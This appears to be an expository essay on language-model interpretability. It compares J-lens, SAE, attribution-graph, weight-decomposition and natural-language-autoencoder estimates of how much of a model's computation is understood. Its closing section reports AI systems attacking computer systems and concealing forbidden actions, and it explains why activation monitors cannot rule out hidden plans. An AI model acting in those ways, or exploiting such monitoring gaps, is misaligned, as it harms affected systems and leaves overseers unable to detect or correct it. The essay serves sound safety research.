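The number words in the sixteen-question test raise the same difficulty. Applying different questions to the same word is the paper's own example of flexible use, but none of the 48 swaps worked. Calling these computations automatic would protect the theory only by making it untestable. The researchers avoid this by also considering that the J-lens vectors may fit numbers poorly. But then a task can survive ablation either because it doesn't use the relevant concept in a shared form or because the lens has the wrong direction for it. Ostrow and colleagues showed that averaging also removes signals whose effects vary between contexts, so some of what looks independent of the J-space may depend on directions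 the lens has missed.

The paper's discussion of its limits offers a more useful criterion, which is that the J-space may be necessary when the model must pass an intermediate result to whichever operation the context requires, but not when a dedicated circuit always uses the result in the same way. This fits the character count, which appears in words when Claude has to report it or find its first letter, but not when Claude only has to break a line. The criterion also suggests why the model might use a common format for "France", since it may have to answer questions about the country's capital, language or currency.

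We can explain line breaks by a mechanism instead of calling them "automatic", because researchers have found heads that compare the count with the line width directly. No comparable account exists of how a model continues a Spanish passage or answers an MMLU question without the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict whether a given computation will use it. A direct test would train a model to use one quantity for a single fixed purpose and another for many purposes, with equal practice on both. If swapping J-lens vectors affected only the model's use of the second quantity, the need to pass results between operations would explain the difference better than the amount of practice.

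## How much of the computation has been accounted for

Swaps and ablations show which tasks depend on word-aligned directions, but they don't measure how much of a model's computation those directions account for. Estimates of how much people understand vary widely. Cammarata estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that people can identify a role for 96 to 98 per cent of the neurons in Qwen3-32B. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's internals is understood, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of an MIT Technology Review article.

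Both could be right, because the percentage explained depends on what is being counted. Cammarata counts neurons whose activity he can describe, and he could describe nearly every neuron while most of the interactions between neurons remain unexplained.

### What each percentage is a share of

| Measure | What it is a share of | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | the variation in activations, usually at one layer | a few very large coordinates |
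| Features named | the entries in one dictionary of features | the size of the dictionary |
| Performance preserved | the model's loss or predictions after a description replaces part of the model | the baseline that counts as zero |
| Causal effect | the change in output when researchers remove or swap a component | the size and kind of the intervention |
| Prompts explained | the prompts that researchers tried | how they chose the prompts |

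The 76.9 per cent that McDougall and colleagues reported for head 10.7, one of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, is a share of causal effect, so it can't be averaged with a share of variance.

A coordinate can carry little of a state's variance but have most of the effect on the output. Suppose a state has two independent coordinates, $a$, which is ±4.36, and $b$, which is ±1, with both signs equally likely. Their variances are 19 and 1, so $b$ carries 5 per cent of the total. Later layers compute the lead of "dog" over "cat" as $0.1a+2b$.

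| State $(a,b)$ | Lead of "dog" | Model's prediction | Prediction from $b$ alone | Prediction from $a$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4.36, 1) | 2.44 | dog | dog | dog |
| (−4.36, 1) | 1.56 | dog | dog | cat |
| (4.36, −1) | −1.56 | cat | cat | dog |
| (−4.36, −1) | −2.44 | cat | cat | cat |

A description that captures only $a$ explains 95 per cent of the variance but predicts no better than chance, while one that captures only $b$ explains 5 per cent of the variance but reproduces every prediction and 95 per cent of the variation in the lead.

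Similarly, when Gurnee and colleagues swapped concepts in Claude to change what it reported, the J-space part of a concept vector had far more effect than the remainder (see the previous section). Yet the J-space part typically accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance.

The researchers made all these changes the same size, which may favour the J-space part. The remainder is nearly four times as long in a real concept vector, so its length could offset its weaker effect at equal size. A related experiment suggests that it doesn't, because when the researchers injected each part while Claude read the user's message, the remainder produced few reports of the concept even at several times the strength.

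### How much J-lens vectors cover

Gurnee and colleagues estimated how many J-lens vectors are active at once by approximating each state with more and more of them. Every added vector reduces the error a little, but so would a random direction, since a large enough set of directions always contains some that fit by chance. So they repeated the procedure with an equally large random set and stopped counting when another J-lens vector reduced the error less than another random one did. The median count was near zero in the first third of the network and about 25 in the middle layers.

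The 25 vectors that the J-lens ranks highest do not represent 25 separate thoughts. The researchers gave Claude lists of 80 words and checked at each comma which of them ranked in the J-lens's top 25 in at least one middle layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far did, however long the list grew, and only one or two did in any single layer. When all the words were animals, nearly the whole list ranked in the top 25 after the first few items, including animals that Claude had not read yet.

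The lens was evidently showing the category, which has many names in the vocabulary. When the list switched from animals to colours, the animal names disappeared from its output within a few words. So the count of 25 is a rough upper limit on how many distinct ideas the lens can detect in a state, and the real number may be much lower.

With the number of vectors set to the median count, the J-lens vectors explained at most 10 per cent more of the variance than the random set did. By this measure, most of the variance in Claude's activations lies outside the J-space.

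Excluding features tied directly to the output, at most about 15 per cent of SAE features align with the J-space. Those outside it mostly concern syntax and bookkeeping, such as loop variables, page ranges and section headers.

A feature for page ranges is as easy to describe as one for France, but it has no J-lens vector of its own because no single token means "the second number in a page range". Much of the information that features like this track is also non-semantic, though it could still help a model predict that a larger number will follow the dash or that a heading is about to end.

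The 15 per cent depends on the dictionary. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* notes that a larger SAE often replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. Suppose 15 of 100 features align with the J-space, and a larger dictionary splits 20 of the other 85 into five each. The aligned share falls to 15 of 180 features, or 8 per cent, although the model hasn't changed. The count also gives a feature that is active once in a million tokens the same weight as one that is active in every sentence.

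### A larger figure from the oracle lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also gives a figure of 31 per cent for a different readout, the oracle lens, on Haiku 4.5. This is a share of whitened variance. Whitening rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction:

$$\tilde h=\Sigma^{-1/2}(h-\bar h),$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation and $\Sigma$ the covariance. In the two-coordinate example, whitening gives $a$ and $b$ a variance of 1 each. A description that captures only $b$ then explains 50 per cent of the variance instead of 5, without having learned anything new.

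The oracle lens doesn't necessarily read three times as much as the J-lens. The 10 per cent is a share of ordinary variance, which a few large directions can dominate, and it includes only the gain over random vectors. Comparing the two lenses would require using the same model, scaling and control.

### Are the early layers empty?

The J-lens finds almost nothing readable in the first third of the network. The lens may fail there, or those layers may contain little that the model could put into words.

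Gurnee and colleagues looked for a change in the model itself with a measurement that doesn't use the J-lens. They gave Claude sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with an ambiguous blend of two countries' embeddings, $(1-\alpha)e_B+\alpha e_A$. They then measured how far the state at that position lay along the line from the pure-$B$ state to the pure-$A$ state.

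In the early layers, the state moved smoothly from one country to the other as $\alpha$ increased. From about layer 38 of 100, it stayed near one end and then jumped to the other at some threshold. The J-lens output also becomes readable around this layer, so the boundary seems to reflect a real change in how the model processes its input. The result doesn't rule out information in the earlier layers, because a state halfway between two countries may still contain information about both.

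Better lenses may account for more of the computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a successor to the J-lens called the J++ lens. The J-lens weights all source positions equally in its average, although some contribute very noisy derivatives. The J++ lens groups similar activations, fits a Jacobian to each group and combines the groups with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad groups. It also passes derivatives back through the network differently, using a technique from a method meant to make early-layer readouts more faithful.

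In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, the J++ lens showed intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens. The coverage figures above come from the older J-lens, so its noise may account for some of the computation they leave out. The J++ lens is still a single matrix per layer with one direction per token, and it has no label for page ranges.

### Information that a lens keeps but doesn't show

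A projection can also retain far more information than its top tokens reveal. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured this in three models that accept images. They showed each model a picture and asked a question such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image? Reply in one word". They then trained linear classifiers to recover facts about the picture from different sets of numbers inside the model.

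The three sets were the full residual stream, a tuned-lens trajectory (the scores for a few chosen tokens at every layer), and the highest scores at the final layer. These are some of the results for Qwen3-VL-8B. The first three columns come from computer-generated scenes and the last from photographs, where the question did not mention people.

| Numbers available to the classifier | Colour of the object asked about | Size of that object | Average error in counting the other objects | Whether the photograph shows a person |
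|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 12% | 50% | 2.00 | 50% |
| Residual stream at the best layer | 85% | 89% | 0.60 | 94% |
| Tuned lens: all spellings of "yes" and "no" | 84% | 87% | 0.74 | 91% |
| Tuned lens: only "yes" and "no" | 62% | 81% | 1.13 | 75% |
| Final layer: only "yes" and "no" | 14% | 56% | 1.78 | 50% |
| Final layer: two scores for each layer of the model | 85% | 81% | 1.27 | 73% |

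The fourth row is the most surprising. Its trajectory contains only the scores of "yes" and "no", but their exact values are enough to identify the object's colour 62 per cent of the time. When the trajectory includes scores for about a dozen spellings of the two words, it retains almost as much information about colour as the full stream does.

The last row uses as many scores as the fourth but takes them all from the final layer. It does better on colour, equally well on size and slightly worse on the other two. Fedzechkina and colleagues conclude that, for the same number of scores, final logits reveal about as much as a trajectory through the whole network.

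These results show how much information the tuned lens retains, but they don't show that it explains nearly all of the model's computation. The vocabulary usually has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so the full set of token scores normally determines the normalised state exactly. A vocabulary projection could therefore retain close to 100 per cent of the information even if nobody could interpret any of the scores. A classifier can also recover facts that the model never uses.

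### Sparse autoencoders and the error they leave

An SAE can have a feature for page ranges, but it reconstructs each activation only approximately, and the part it misses can greatly affect the model's predictions. Researchers can measure this effect by replacing the model's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions and checking how much worse the model predicts text.

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually reduced a language model's performance to about that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Similarly, OpenAI found that inserting an SAE with 16 million features at a single layer of GPT-4 reduced its performance to that of a model trained with 10 per cent of the compute. Tracing a circuit requires SAEs at several layers at once, which could make the loss larger.

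Many papers instead report the share of the loss that the SAE recovers,

$$\frac{\mathcal L_{\text{zero}}-\mathcal L_{\text{SAE}}}{\mathcal L_{\text{zero}}-\mathcal L_{\text{original}}},$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after setting the activations to zero. Leo Gao, in a reply to Bushnaq, called the resulting numbers misleadingly big. Zeroing a layer can wreck a model, so nearly any reconstruction looks good by comparison. The last improvements in a model's loss are also the most expensive to achieve, and a share of the loss treats them like the cheap early ones. Neel Nanda replied that finding the right curve for converting loss into compute is difficult, so Bushnaq's figures are rough extrapolations.

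The unexplained error limits what we can infer from the feature counts above. The estimate that at most 15 per cent of SAE features align with the J-space covers only the features the SAE found, and leaves out whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

### Tracing one prompt at a time

Attribution graphs link features to explain how a model reached a particular answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced them in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They trained a cross-layer transcoder, which is a relative of the SAE. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reproduce the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones, so the features can stand in for the MLPs.

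To explain how the model processes a prompt, the researchers run the prompt through it, hold the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values from that run, and add error terms for whatever the transcoder misses. Each feature then affects later features linearly, so the researchers can calculate the strength of every connection, keep the strong ones and draw them as a graph. One graph traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit".

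When the transcoder replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer model, with no error terms added, the most likely next token stayed the same about half the time. Lindsey and colleagues report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

That quarter is the share of prompts, selected by the researchers, for which they judged the results satisfying. It doesn't mean that they understood a quarter of the model, or even all of the computation behind a successful example. Because the method freezes the attention patterns, its graphs can't explain why a head attended where it did. Most of the lenses also leave QK circuits unexplained, although this method's features can represent many things that no token names.

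### Decomposing the weights

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by researchers at the company Goodfire and elsewhere, starts from the weights and includes attention. It decomposes a four-layer model with 67 million parameters in four steps:

1. Write each weight matrix as $W=\sum_c u_cv_c^{\top}+\Delta$. Each piece $u_cv_c^{\top}$ reads one direction and writes another, and $\Delta$ is a small remainder.
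2. Train a separate network to predict, at every position in a text, how important each piece is there, with a value $g_c$ between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply each piece by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1, and penalise any change in the model's output. Some of these numbers are random, while a search picks others to do as much damage as possible.
4. Penalise high values of $g_c$, so that as few pieces as possible count as important.

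Unlike the singular vectors discussed earlier, the pieces don't have to be perpendicular, and they can outnumber the dimensions of the matrix. The third step guards against discarding pieces that cancel each other out. Suppose one piece adds 3 to the logit of "dog" and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so both might seem unimportant under a simpler test. But removing only one changes the output, so the method has to keep them.

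The decomposition uses about 10,000 pieces, and on average about 205 of them, or 2 per cent, are important at any one position. A description can use this few pieces and still be inaccurate, so the researchers checked its accuracy by running the model without $\Delta$ and measuring its loss. They converted each loss into a share of training compute by finding the point in the original training run at which the model had the same loss.

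| Version of the model | Loss | Training compute preserved | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% | 99.9% |
| Unimportant pieces scaled at random | 2.84 | 27% | 98% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% | 96% |

In the last column, 0 per cent corresponds to a loss of 10.83, the loss from guessing uniformly over the 50,277 tokens. On this scale, the version in the bottom row recovers 96 per cent of the loss, but it predicts no better than the original model did after 8 per cent of its training.

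The decomposition did less well in worst-case tests. A search for the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant pieces produced a KL divergence from the original predictions of 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160 steps. The researchers argue that a faithful decomposition need not withstand every such attack, but pieces labelled unimportant can still ruin the output when combined.

The pieces capture several computations that lenses tend to miss. One group of pieces in the query matrices responds at the positions right after the first token, whatever the words are. Another piece, in a key matrix, responds to words such as "there" and "it" when they are likely to precede "is". Most query and key pieces spread across several heads, so studying one head at a time would split them. The method hasn't yet been shown to give similar results in a large model, and it leaves out the embedding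 and unembedding matrices.

### Explaining a state in sentences

A natural-language autoencoder replaces the dictionary with ordinary text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation from a middle or late layer and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from these paragraphs alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close.

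The autoencoders explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance on three Claude models, but this figure measures something different from the J-space's 10 per cent. The J-space figure is the variance explained by a sum of about 25 fixed vectors, minus what random vectors explain. The autoencoders' reconstructor is a large part of a language model and can do a lot of computation on the text it receives. If the explanation paraphrases the original passage, the reconstructor can arrive at a similar state by processing the paraphrase much as the original model processed the passage.

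The training procedure suggests that this accounts for a good part of the figure. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained both copies on summaries that Claude had written from the text without seeing the activations, and this alone brought the variance explained to between 30 and 40 per cent. The gains during reinforcement learning show that the explanations came to include more of the activation's content. A reader may not recognise all of it, because the reward does not require the text to be true or even readable, although a penalty for drifting too far from the initial model helps to keep it readable.

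Some claims in the explanations are false. For example, an explanation for a passage about a historical dynasty may mention a king who doesn't appear in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these false claims usually fit the theme of the passage, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. A recurring theme is therefore stronger evidence than a single sentence in an explanation.

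They also tested whether the explanations describe something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", and the explanation mentioned this plan. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the explanation, along with related words, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's state. When the added difference was strong enough, the line ended in "mouse" or "house", though steering worked only about half the time and some of the verses were odd. This result supports the explanation's claim about the plan, but it doesn't test the explanation's other claims or show how the plan formed.

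### Two ways to read the gap

The J-space leaves at least nine tenths of the variance and most SAE features unexplained. This remainder may contain computation that the vocabulary has no words for. Alternatively, the figures may overstate how much computation is missing, because variance may be a poor measure of computation and SAE features a poor unit for counting it.

Several findings are good evidence of computation outside the J-space. Claude decides where to break lines without using number words, attention heads use sinks to switch off, and entropy neurons adjust confidence by writing to directions that the unembedding barely reads. Removing the strongest J-lens directions also left most predictions of ordinary text intact, so the rest of the activation must contribute to those predictions.

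But this doesn't mean that nine tenths of the computation happens there. Variance can carry little content. The massive activations at the first token are an extreme example, since the model works equally well when researchers replace them with constants. Directions also differ in how strongly later layers respond to them. When Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions into the next MLP, it amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. It amplified the half of SAE features least aligned with the J-space about as much as random directions.

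This test presents each direction alone, but a neuron may respond differently when the rest of the activation is present. Attention heads may also use directions that the MLP does not. In the early middle layers, the MLP amplified the most J-space-aligned SAE features even more than the J-lens vectors, which suggests that the lens only approximates the directions the model uses.

The choice of unit may matter even more. Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on individual neurons too early. Because some neurons seemed to mix unrelated things, researchers came to think that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily and that only a tool such as an SAE could separate them. He now thinks most of these mixtures have an ordinary explanation. One neuron that responded to "iy" came to respond to "diy" during training, and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw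 only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the neuron responded to two unrelated things.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main function, and another 7 per cent have two related ones. He warns that these shares depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one function. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch.

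*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), related work at Goodfire, tests performance more directly. It reports that removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in mixture-of-experts models raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. In Goodfire's small model, a 2.9 per cent rise would bring the loss from 2.71 to 2.79. According to the table above, that is equivalent to losing between 18 and 73 per cent of the training compute. The conversion would be different for the larger models, so this doesn't refute the claim, but a small change in loss can correspond to a large change in ability.

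The two readings are compatible, and the evidence partly supports both. Bookkeeping and other unnamed computation clearly exists, but the share of variance or features outside the J-space is a poor estimate of its amount. A better way to estimate how much the J-space accounts for would be to keep only the J-space part of every state, replace the rest with averages, and calculate how much training compute a model would need to reach the resulting loss. Replacing the J-space part with averages instead would give the corresponding figure for the rest. The two results need not add up to 100 per cent, because many predictions may need both parts, while others may need only one and work with either.

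### Why researchers turned away from complete accounts

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to break models down into understandable components and explain how these work together. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted substantially over the past year towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them.

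Anthropic changed its approach partly because, as Lindsey writes, a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved hard to achieve, while translating internal activity into text is turning out to be tractable. Safety researchers also now need to find out why models misbehave, catch misbehaviour as it happens, and predict how training will affect a model.

Some of this used to be possible by reading a model's written reasoning. Lindsey fears that written reasoning will become less informative as models do more of their thinking internally. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Tools that inspect activations could provide some of the missing information.

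A partial readout can also help investigators explain past incidents, even if it covers little of the variance. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions. Explaining such an incident often depends on knowing what the model was representing when it acted.

Partial coverage is a more serious problem when a monitor has to rule something out than when it only has to provide leads. A readout that shows "fraud" gives investigators something to test, but the absence of the word doesn't rule out fraud, because the model may have represented the plan for it in a form that the tool can't read. Anthropic already runs monitors based on text translations of internal activity, but Lindsey considers them too unreliable to be a primary line of defence.
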